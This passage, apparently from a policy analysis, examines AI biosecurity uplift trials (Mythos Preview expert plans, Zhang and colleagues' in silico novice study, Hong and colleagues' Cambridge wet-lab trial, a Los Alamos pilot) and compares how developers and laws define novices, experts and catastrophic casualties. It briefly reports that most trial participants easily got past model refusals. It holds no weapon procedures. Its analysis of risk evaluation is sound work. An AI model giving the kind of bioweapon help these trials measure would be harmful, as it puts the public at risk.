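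The gap between 0.64 and 0.37 was statistically significant, but none of the plans counted as fully viable. *RSP Evaluations* reports that plans by people with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for people with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. If the graders had only passed or failed each plan, both groups would have scored zero and the trial would have shown no uplift.

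Whether the help was "meaningful" then depends on whether partial progress counts. The help doesn't seem to meet OpenAI's word "enables", because nobody in the trial could do the whole job even on paper, but "significantly help" can include partial progress. There is a good argument for treating partial progress as a warning, since a team can correct some of its mistakes with more work and a later model may remove more of them. It is weaker evidence that a model has already crossed a threshold, because a weapon that fails at one essential step doesn't work.

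### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) reports a larger written trial. The team, mainly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests. Ten people without a scientific background worked through many tasks over two months, alternating between having AI models and having only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task under one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those in the AI condition could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, after its release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

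Zhang and colleagues report in the abstract that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than novices without them. In the results, they report that accuracy rose from approximately 5% to over 17%, and they label the interval around 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) as an odds-ratio interval. The 4.16 therefore appears to be an odds ratio rather than a ratio of accuracies.

Odds compare successes with failures. Someone who is right 5% of the time has 5 successes for every 95 failures, and someone who is right 17% of the time has 17 for every 83. The same result then gives three different numbers:

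- Difference: 17% − 5% = 12 percentage points
- Ratio: 17% ÷ 5% = 3.4
- Odds ratio: (17 ÷ 83) ÷ (5 ÷ 95) = about 3.9

Rounding can explain the remaining gap between 3.9 and 4.16, since accuracies of 5% and just under 18% would give 4.16. If novices with models had been 4.16 times as accurate, they would have been right about 21% of the time.

The error is modest here because right answers were rare, and odds and probabilities are nearly equal for rare events. The difference is larger for common ones. If a model raised success from 50% to 80%, people would be 1.6 times as successful, but the odds ratio would be 4. Researchers have good reasons to calculate odds ratios, which suit the usual statistical models for right and wrong answers and have no upper limit however well the comparison group does. But describing an odds ratio as "times more accurate" can mislead readers.

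If novices without models were right 5% of the time, odds ratios of 2.63 and 6.87, the ends of the interval, correspond to about 12% and 27% with models. So the gain was probably between 7 and 22 percentage points, and even the low end more than doubles the novices' accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues switch between measures when they compare individual tests. On SecureBio's test of practical virology, novices scored 0.277 with models and 0.051 without. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, they scored 0.413 and 0.104, a gap the paper describes as "even larger". The difference was larger, at 0.309 against 0.226, but the ratio was smaller, at 4.0 against 5.4.

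The same thing happens between trials. The ratio ranks the in silico novice trial highest of the three below, and the difference ranks it lowest:

| Trial | Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, planning | 25% | 63% | 38 points | 2.5 | 4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, experts | 37% | 64% | 27 points | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, all tests | 5% | 17% | 12 points | 3.4 | 20 |

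The three trials used different tasks and scoring, so the table can't show which model helped most. It does show why a cut-off such as 2.8 from one trial can't be applied to another. The simplest remedy is for researchers to publish both groups' scores with any ratio, so readers can calculate the measure they need.

Ratios also grow quickly when several steps must all succeed. Suppose a project needed five correct answers in a row, each as hard as the average question in Zhang and colleagues' trial. At 5% accuracy, the chance of getting all five is about 1 in 3 million, and at 17% it is about 1 in 7,000. The second chance is about 450 times the first, but the project would still almost certainly fail. Real steps may be much easier than these questions, and people can try again, so this isn't an estimate of danger.

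### What the novices gained

Zhang and colleagues present strong evidence that models helped novices on written biology tests. Novices with models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets of tests, and they beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, including the virology test. The comparison with experts slightly favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

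The exception was a long virology exercise, in which novices scored 0.534 with models and 0.582 without. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models didn't help because every participant had received the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. On other tasks, the models may therefore have helped partly by finding the right source. This result is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out a required part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

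On many of the tests, the models working alone did better than the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.492 and novices with models scored 0.253, so the novices could have done better by copying the best model's answers. On a written test, an answer the model supplies counts as much as one the person worked out. In a laboratory, the person has to put the answer into practice, recognise when something has gone wrong and decide whether to trust the next suggestion.

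The novices were overconfident in their answers. When those with models said they were 100% confident, they averaged about 0.45, so they were wrong more often than right. Those without models averaged about 0.35 at the same stated confidence. Models improved both the answers and people's sense of their own accuracy, but a novice who acted on every answer that felt certain would still make many mistakes.

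Zhang and colleagues also write in their results that 89.6% of the people with models gave "no indication of difficulty" in getting past safeguards. In the abstract, they write that most participants "reported little difficulty", which is a stronger claim because some people may not have mentioned difficulties they had. The finding still suggests that refusals did little to stop these participants.

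They conclude that governments and developers should either show that models "do not meaningfully reduce the difficulty of dangerous biology" or add much stronger protections. Like Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, they put the burden of proof on whoever claims a model is safe. But they don't say how large a reduction would be meaningful, so a developer would have to choose its own figure. They acknowledge that the trial covered only digital tasks and doesn't show what would happen in a laboratory.

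### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

Until May 2026, both of Anthropic's biology thresholds used the words "significantly help". In the April version of its policy, the upper threshold covered models that could significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make and use weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes like COVID-19. On 26 May, Anthropic replaced the upper threshold with one for models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". It did not change the wording of the lower threshold.

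The upper threshold now requires more help than it used to. Under the old wording, a model that saved an expert team a year of work could meet it, since a year is significant help. Under the new wording, the model has to replace a world-leading specialist, and the team has to be able to get from designing an agent to spreading it.

But other changes to the definition made the threshold easier to meet. A weapon now needs to be only about as harmful as COVID-19, instead of far worse. The example attacker is now a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and a stronger team needs less help from the model to succeed. Because the baseline is 2023, help that free chatbots already give in 2026 also counts towards the threshold.

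The new threshold is therefore harder for some models to cross and easier for others. If a model halves the time an expert team needs to make something far worse than COVID-19, but the team still needs a leading specialist, the model would probably have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one. A model that replaces the specialist, but only for weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, would cross the new threshold but would not have crossed the old one. The new wording also makes it easier to argue that a model is below the threshold if it improves experts' plans without making them viable, as Mythos Preview did in the trial.

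The new wording is easier to test in one respect, because it requires the model to replace a specialist. Researchers could compare teams that have the model with teams that have a real specialist. Anthropic's expert trials compared people who had the model with people who had the internet. That comparison measures how much the model helps, but not whether it can replace a specialist. A team with Mythos Preview might do much better than a team with a search engine but much worse than a team with the right specialist.

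The definition is still somewhat vague. It assumes that scarce expertise is the "primary barrier" to novel weapons and that recruiting one specialist would overcome it. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that some skills belong to a team and disappear when it breaks up, one recruit might not be enough, and it would be unclear what the model had to substitute for.

"Significantly" also remains in Anthropic's recommendation that developers with a model above the threshold make a strong argument that attackers "will not become significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security against theft at about the fourth level of a RAND scale, and safeguards that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get around. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current biology safeguards to more kinds of use, and to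 advise policymakers on how to detect the most worrying threats early.

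## Who counts as a novice

Writers on AI and biological weapons disagree about how much biology a novice can know. A history graduate who has never taken a science course is a novice at biology in the everyday sense. A working virologist would also call a biology graduate a novice if their only laboratory experience was a few practical classes. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines novices as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which, read literally, excludes the history graduate. The biological part of *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* would have excluded both as participants, the history graduate for knowing too little and the biology graduate for knowing too much.

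Every trial also needs a rule for whom to admit. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues accepted only people who had never worked in a wet lab. The table lists definitions from companies and a US executive order, then the entry rules of five trials.

| Source | Who counts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 framework | Anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course |
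| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Anyone with "a basic relevant technical background" |
| Anthropic, lower biology threshold | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as "undergraduate STEM degrees" (science, technology, engineering or mathematics) |
| Google | Attackers with low to medium resources |
| Meta | Varies by scenario; one involves a group with extensive resources |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, since rescinded) | "Non-experts", with no definition |
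| OpenAI's 2024 trial, student group | At least one university biology course |
| Amazon study, biology group | At least one college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or similar, but no completed biology degree |
| Hong and colleagues | At most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | No wet-lab experience |
| Zhang and colleagues | Little or no experience of complex biological experiments, by their own account |

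Most of these rules classify people by education or time in a laboratory, but Google's classifies them by resources. A virologist with a doctorate and no savings has low resources but is not a novice in the usual sense.

It isn't clear whether the "basic relevant background" in OpenAI's 2025 definition of a novice is a minimum or a maximum. If it is a minimum, people with biology doctorates count as novices. If it is a maximum, they don't, and the framework has a gap. A model that helped them make known weapons but was no use to anyone less trained would not be rated High, because it wouldn't enable novices. It would not be rated Critical either, because that level requires a highly dangerous new threat or laboratory work without people. The 2023 framework would have rated such a model Medium, a level that OpenAI has since abolished.

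The Amazon researchers set both a minimum and a maximum level of education for novices. They wanted a minimum because a person with no technical literacy can't carry out a model's instructions, but an advanced class at an American high school is enough to meet it. The maximum excludes anyone who has finished a biology degree, so a biology student stops qualifying as a novice at graduation. That cutoff is arbitrary, but other researchers can at least copy it.

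None of the definitions covers skill with AI, although it may matter as much as knowledge of biology. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience in evaluating language models or writing prompts, and Zhang and colleagues describe their novices as ranging from undergraduates to "expert red teamers", people who test systems by attacking them. Such people count as novices because they lack expertise in biology, but they already know how to get answers out of a chatbot.

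### The laboratory trial of 2025

Before 2026, the published evidence about novices in a real laboratory came from pilots with ten people or fewer. Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Luca Righetti, one of the two senior authors, had criticised OpenAI in 2024 for using multiple-choice tests to judge how much its models helped novices.

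The team randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the companies' safety classifiers switched off, and it got new models, including GPT-5, as they came out. Before the assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using language models.

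Participants had five tasks, all with materials chosen for safety: measuring small amounts of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The team told participants what to achieve but not how, and staff gave no technical advice. Participants had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

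The team's preregistered main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). People with AI were therefore 0.79 times as likely to complete all three, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Because so few people succeeded, the data are consistent with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

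The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. However, the team tested several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons, so a single significant result is only suggestive.

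Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. It estimated that the success rate on a typical task of this kind would be 1.42 times as high with AI as with the internet alone, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 people in 100 would succeed without AI, this means about 28 would succeed with it, with an interval from 15 to 52. The model gave an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The team had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the registered comparison.

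The 1.42-fold gain is an estimate for a hypothetical average task and doesn't apply equally to every real task. Compounding it over three steps would give a nearly threefold gain, but the same model's estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The trial's step-by-step results also support a modest effect. The team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people got past each. The AI group was ahead on 21. Counting only finished work misses this kind of progress, as with the expert plans in Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview.

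### Why the trial could not settle the question

Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. Biologists and skilled forecasters surveyed for a companion study predicted 12% and 27%. Only about 6% actually completed them, and at that rate the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

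If AI raised the completion rate by the estimated factor of 1.42, from 6.6% to about 9.4%, a trial using the team's own standards for error would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. This trial had 77 and 76, so its finding of "no significant difference" is accurate but gives little reassurance.

The upper end of the interval is more informative, and suggests that mid-2025 models made people like these at most about 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. The written trial by Zhang and colleagues, which used similar models, found a larger gain in accuracy, so the written results overstated how much the models helped people in the laboratory.

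Growing cells takes clean technique and a trained eye, which scholars usually describe as tacit knowledge that people learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the trial's internet-only group grew cells without a teacher, and those who succeeded needed a median of four attempts, compared with three for those who had AI. This suggests that this skill, at least, does not require a long apprenticeship. Participants did much worse than expected at assembling DNA, which depends more on analysing sequences. For that task, the models often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups asked for the right materials at similar rates.

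Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong. Hong and colleagues thought benchmarks may overstate what models do for untrained people, and that their own trial may understate what more practised users could achieve.

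The trial left out problems that an attacker would face, because the team supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants did the tasks separately without joining them into one project. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill in using them keep improving. The models in the trial are more than a year old.

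### The novices in the trial

The entry rule limited participants' time in a laboratory but not their education. The paper's table of participants shows that 134 of the 153 (88%) came from STEM fields, although the main text gives 82% and says that half of all participants came from biological fields. Ninety-four people had at least a year of college but no degree, and 22 had a bachelor's or master's degree. The average age was about 23 or 24. The team recruited in the Boston area, partly through universities, and needed people who were free for half of every working day all summer.

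The participants are best described as scientifically educated people who had hardly worked in a laboratory. On a survey of practical biology experience scored from 0 to 30, the median was 3 in one group and 4 in the other. They come close to Anthropic's "undergraduate STEM degrees", although most hadn't finished theirs, and they also fit OpenAI's "basic relevant technical background". The sample was well chosen for testing the companies' thresholds, but it is much weaker evidence about a randomly chosen member of the public.

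Complete beginners would probably finish fewer tasks than these participants, with or without AI. AI might help them more, because they have no experience to rely on, or less, because they may not be able to tell when its advice is wrong. The team found no sign that previous biology experience changed the effect of AI on growing cells, but with this many participants they could only have detected a large difference.

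By chance, the AI group also had more people with a bachelor's or master's degree, fifteen compared with seven in the internet group. If a degree helps, this imbalance favoured the AI group, which still did no better on the core tasks. The numbers are too small to support firm conclusions.

### The pilot at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson and colleagues had run a similar pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, published in December 2025. They recruited ten employees with no wet-lab experience and asked each to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

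On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the job and one of the five without it did. If ChatGPT had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about half the time. Everyone who failed could try once more, and the paper gives final totals of four in five with ChatGPT and three in five without. The second total doesn't match the paper's own account, in which two people in the internet group succeeded, one on each attempt.

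Another weakness of the pilot as a test of unaided novices is that an expert stepped in when participants got stuck. The expert tried not to give away the next step but might, for example, help someone write a better prompt. This could have raised the success rate in both groups and narrowed the gap between them. Employees of a national laboratory are also unlikely to be typical of people without biology training.

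Romero-Severson and colleagues say the study was too small for statistically significant results. They correctly call the results consistent with uplift, but many other results would have been too. The pilot shows that a hands-on test with beginners is feasible, and it revealed problems that no written test would. In early runs, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The text-only o1 seems to have fixed that, but users reported that its long answers slowed them down.

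The pilot also shows that the choice of novices can determine what a trial can detect. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody in the comparison group can complete, because AI has little room to help if most people succeed without it. They judged their own task too easy. In Hong and colleagues' trial, too few people in either group finished to reveal a moderate effect. The same tasks might have worked better if the first team had recruited people with slightly less training and the second had recruited people with slightly more.

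### Who counts as an expert

The meaning of "expert" varies as much as that of "novice", which matters because many claims about AI take the form "better than experts". The best-known example comes from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical virology. Specialists averaged about 22% on it, and Zhang and colleagues note that a leading model did better than 94% of them.

The specialists' average of 22% is low partly because each question lists several statements, and an answer is marked correct only if the person picks all the true ones and none of the false ones. If a question has five statements and a virologist judges each correctly 74% of the time, the chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. On the same assumption, the novices with AI in Zhang and colleagues' trial, who scored 27.7%, judged about 77% of statements correctly. Those without AI, who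 scored 5.1%, judged about 55% correctly, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The specialists knew a good deal, but they were timed and could not ask colleagues, restrictions that don't apply in their jobs. "Outperforms expert virologists" accurately describes the scores, but a reader may take it to mean that the model could replace a virologist.

Other documents use different criteria for experts. The experts in OpenAI's 2024 trial had doctorates and professional laboratory experience. The Amazon study accepted advanced doctoral students as technical experts to grade the plans, yet its own scale for rating the model's teaching placed "a PhD student or teaching assistant" one level below an expert.

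The experts in Anthropic's upper biology threshold are a much smaller group, perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. OpenAI explains "novice" in a parenthesis in its framework but doesn't explain "expert", a term it uses to define its Critical level. A model that lets an advanced doctoral student develop a new threat is more alarming than one that lets a world authority do so, because there are far more doctoral students at that level than world authorities. The Critical definition covers both models if the student and the authority both count as experts.

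### People with some training

The trials mostly leave out the many people whose expertise falls between that of novices and world authorities, such as biology graduates, laboratory technicians and people with a recent doctorate in another branch of biology. These people can already handle the equipment. They may also be able to tell when a chatbot is wrong, which novices often can't. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason AI tools seem to speed up trained researchers more than they helped the beginners in the trial.

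One reason the Amazon researchers gave for leaving out medium-skill and high-skill people was that they already know enough to plan or carry out an attack, so including them would inflate the measured effect of AI. That doesn't follow if the trial compares them with equally skilled people without AI, whose results would show what skill alone achieves. It's also doubtful that they already know enough, since none of the biologists with doctorates in Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview produced a fully viable plan, even with the model.

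The better reason given for testing novices is that most safety frameworks are about whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat, and a trial of experts doesn't measure that. But many people with some training may also be unable to pose a threat on their own, and may need only a little help to do so.

How much each group matters depends on how many of its members would try and how much AI raises their chance of success. This example uses invented figures:

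| Group | People who try | Success without AI | Success with AI | Extra successes expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 100 | 0% | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| Biology graduates | 10 | 1% | 5% | 0.4 |
| Specialists | 0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.01 |

(A tenth of a person means a one-in-ten chance that a single specialist tries.) Here the graduates account for nearly all the added danger, even though ten times as many beginners make the attempt, because graduates start close enough to success for some help to matter and outnumber the specialists. But the ranking would change if AI raised the beginners' chance to 1% instead of 0.01%. They would then add one expected success, more than twice as many as the graduates. People who worry mainly about beginners may therefore agree with the reasoning of people who worry mainly about graduates and differ only about these numbers.

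The evidence about trained people comes from work on paper, such as OpenAI's 2024 trial and Anthropic's trials with biologists who have doctorates. Nobody seems to have published a wet-lab trial of people with some biology training. The July 2026 Amazon study lists three wet-lab trials in its table of earlier work, with 8, 10 and 153 participants, and identifies none of them as a test of trained biologists. The two largest recruited people with little or no laboratory experience.

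Such a trial would need fewer people than one with beginners, because more of the participants would complete the tasks. Suppose 30 in 100 biology graduates could complete a set of tasks with the internet alone, and AI made them 1.42 times as likely to succeed. By the same rough calculation as before, researchers would need about 250 people in each group, compared with 1,600 for beginners.

Finding a suitable task would be harder. Romero-Severson and colleagues put safety first among the qualities a task needs, followed by enough difficulty to leave room for AI to help. Growing harmless cells is difficult enough for a beginner but routine for someone with a doctorate in biology, and a task that would challenge such a person is likely to be closer to the work that everyone wants to prevent. Researchers could make a harmless task difficult in other ways, for example with a short deadline or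 missing supplies, which the Los Alamos team suggests for beginners. Biologists would also have to give up weeks of paid work to take part, so each participant would probably cost more than in Cambridge.

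## How many casualties count as mass casualties

A claim that AI helps novices make a "mass-casualty" weapon leaves unclear how many victims there would be and whether they would die. Armies count the wounded as casualties as well as the dead, but many readers take the word to mean deaths. The two counts can differ greatly for germs and chemicals, which often make far more people ill than they kill. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, with salmonella. They made 751 people ill and killed nobody, so the attack caused 751 casualties if the word includes people made ill, and none if it means only deaths.

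"Mass casualty" has no agreed threshold either. Emergency planners usually call an event a mass-casualty incident if it produces more patients than local services can treat. Thirty badly hurt people might meet that definition in a remote village but not in central London. The definition works for a hospital deciding whether to call for help, but not for a developer judging a model that people could misuse anywhere.

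### The developers' numbers

Developers mostly avoid the phrase "mass casualty" and write about "catastrophic" or "severe" harm. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic defined catastrophic risks as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and noted that the worst catastrophes could be much worse. The definition covered only direct damage, so it left out harm from broader social changes in which AI plays an indirect part.

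OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses similar figures, defining "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Because this includes the injured, an attack that killed 300 people and gravely injured 3,000 would meet OpenAI's definition but fall short of Anthropic's 2023 example. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

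xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has used a much lower figure. In August 2025, xAI (2025) said it focused particularly on requests that carried a real risk of more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damages, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. The casualty figure includes only deaths. xAI used it to describe dangerous requests, while OpenAI uses its figure to decide which model abilities to track. xAI has since issued new frameworks. The December version (xAI, 2025) covered catastrophic risk as California law defines it, among other risks. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026) opens with a broader reference to "significant risks".

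Google and Meta give no number. Google separates "severe" harm from harm that is "significant but not severe", but its glossary explains neither. A model that reaches the level for severe harm needs a safety case, a reviewable argument that Google has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The lower level requires only a risk assessment. A reader can't tell which level would apply to a model that helped someone kill 300 people.

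Meta sorts biological and chemical weapons into "medium-impact" and "high-impact" without defining either term. It treats the spread of known medium-impact weapons as a catastrophic outcome if the people who gain them have low or moderate skill. For highly skilled people, it counts only high-impact weapons. Meta also defines catastrophic outcomes as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects on humanity. Either medium-impact weapons can also have effects that severe, or some of the outcomes on Meta's list don't fit its definition.

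METR, an outside group that wants developers to adopt such policies, has also offered numbers. Its *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies whose models lag behind the most advanced ones. In a footnote, METR acknowledges that definitions of catastrophic risk vary and suggests defining it as thousands of deaths or the equivalent of billions of dollars in damage.

### The legislators' numbers

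California's legislature passed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter AI safety bill, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill covered biological weapons used "in a manner that results in mass casualties" but gave no number. A cyberattack on critical infrastructure could qualify by causing either mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, but the bill gave no damage alternative for biological weapons. If it had become law, a court would have had to decide how many victims were enough, probably after an attack.

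SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people in a single incident, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. This definition determines what developers have to plan for, because the law defines a developer's "frontier AI framework" as its documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, according to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack.

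New York's legislature set a higher number when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law, so 100 is probably no longer New York's figure.

In a June proposal for AI laws, Anthropic (2026) recommended defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53.

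| Text | People harmed | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 policy | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic, 2026 policy, lower biology threshold | "Catastrophic damages", no number | No number |
| Anthropic, 2026 policy, upper biology threshold | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse | No number |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
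| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion |
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion |
| Google | "Severe" or "significant", no number | No number |
| Meta | "Medium-impact" or "high-impact", no number | No number |
| METR, template | Thousands of deaths | Billions of dollars |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", no number | None for biological weapons |
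| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| Anthropic, June 2026 proposal | In line with SB 53 | In line with SB 53 |

### One company, two definitions

OpenAI uses the phrase "severe harm" in both of its documents in the table, but with very different numbers. In the *Preparedness Framework*, it means thousands of people dead or gravely injured. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with the law, it includes a risk of more than 50 deaths. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the figures differ by a factor of 40 or more. OpenAI warns that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, but a reader who sees "severe harm" in a press statement cannot tell which meaning applies.

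Both documents nevertheless define the biological capability that matters as meaningful help for novices compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI treats a model that crosses that line as a risk under both documents, without separately assessing whether it helps with an attack that kills 60 people or one that kills 6,000.

OpenAI's summary of SB 53 also mentions only fatalities, whereas the law counts people who are killed or seriously injured. An attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 200 would meet the legal definition but not OpenAI's summary of it. OpenAI probably isn't claiming a narrower duty, because it introduces the figure with "including" and says elsewhere in the document that it covers catastrophic risks as California defines them. Copying the law's wording would remove the doubt.

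Anthropic addresses the conflict in a footnote, where it says that "catastrophic risk" in its policy refers generally to the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It calls this the term's "plain meaning" and leaves SB 53's definition to its compliance documents, because it wants the policy to focus on the worst risks instead of expanding to cover every legal obligation. That is a reasonable aim, particularly if each state or country adopts its own threshold.

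Using "catastrophic risk" in two senses can mislead readers. Suppose Anthropic thought one of its models had a substantial chance of contributing to an attack that killed 60 people, and almost no chance of contributing to anything worse. It could truthfully write in a Risk Report that the catastrophic risk was very low, but would have to treat the same risk as catastrophic in its compliance documents. SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that uses both senses would therefore be wise to define the phrase each time, as would a journalist quoting it.

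The footnote also makes Anthropic's lower biology threshold harder to interpret. That threshold, which also covers chemical weapons, concerns known weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". If "catastrophic" has the footnote's meaning there too, a weapon must be able to threaten humanity or destabilise the world, and hardly any known chemical weapon could do that. Anthropic presumably means something smaller, perhaps the thousands of deaths in its 2023 policy, but it no longer gives that figure.

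Anthropic therefore recommends SB 53's definition to lawmakers but doesn't use it in its own policy. These positions are compatible, because a court needs a threshold it can apply to a particular case, while a company deciding where to put its effort may care most about the worst outcomes. But Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for events of very different sizes when it calls for laws and when it describes its own work.

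xAI's December approach is simpler for readers, because it puts the statutory definition inside the company's own framework and adds other risks to it. The drawback is that a company that does this has to revise its safety policy whenever the law changes.

### What the money figures imply

Most of the definitions that give a number of victims also give a sum of money, and either is enough. Dividing the money by the number of people shows how much damage the writers treated as equivalent to one victim. This calculation takes "thousands" as 2,000, "billions" as $2 billion and "hundreds of billions" as $200 billion:

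- Anthropic in 2023 and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*: $200 billion ÷ 2,000 = $100 million per person
- SB 53: $1 billion ÷ 50 = $20 million per person
- xAI in August 2025: $1 billion ÷ 100 = $10 million per person
- METR's template: $2 billion ÷ 2,000 = $1 million per person

US agencies usually value preventing one death at a little over $10 million when they weigh the cost of safety rules, so the ratio of dollars to deaths in xAI's figures is close to normal government practice. These ratios seem unintended and may simply come from choosing round numbers, but they affect which attacks count. An attack that killed nobody but caused $5 billion of damage to buildings would be catastrophic by the figures of SB 53, xAI and METR, but would fall far below the figures of Anthropic's 2023 policy and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

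The definitions also differ in the kind of damage they count. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts "economic damage", which would include wages and sales lost while frightened people stayed at home. California's SB 53 counts damage to property or loss of it, which may not include lost wages and sales. A biological attack destroys little property directly, so most of its cost might not count under SB 53.

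### Four events against the lines

Three past attacks and one pandemic show what these definitions would include. COVID-19 was not an attack, but Anthropic uses it as a measure.

| Event | Deaths | Injured or ill |
|---|---|---|
| Salmonella poisonings, Oregon, 1984 | 0 | 751 ill, of whom 45 went to hospital |
| Sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, 1995 (chemical) | 13, and a 14th victim in 2020 | About 50 severely injured; more than 5,000 sought treatment |
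| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | 5 | 17 others infected |
| COVID-19 | More than 7 million reported | Hundreds of millions infected |

Suppose that an AI model had contributed enough to each event to satisfy the rest of every definition. The number of victims, or the cost, would then decide whether the event counted:

| Definition | Oregon | Tokyo | Anthrax letters | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
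| SB 53 | Unclear | Probably | Only by cost, if at all | Yes |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Only by cost, if at all | Yes |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | No | No | Only by cost, if at all | Yes |
| xAI, August 2025 | No | No | Only by cost, if at all | Yes |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | No | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2023 policy | No | No | No | Yes |
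| Anthropic, 2026 upper threshold | No | No | No | Yes |

It is unclear whether the Oregon poisonings would meet SB 53's threshold, because that depends on which injuries count as "serious". If only injuries that put the victim in hospital count, there were 45, just short of the threshold. If several days of severe illness at home also counts, there were probably hundreds. The attackers also contaminated restaurants over several weeks, so a court would have to decide whether that was a single incident.

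The Tokyo sarin attack killed or severely injured roughly 60 people, slightly more than SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. OpenAI's summary of the same law mentions only deaths, and by that measure the attack falls far short.

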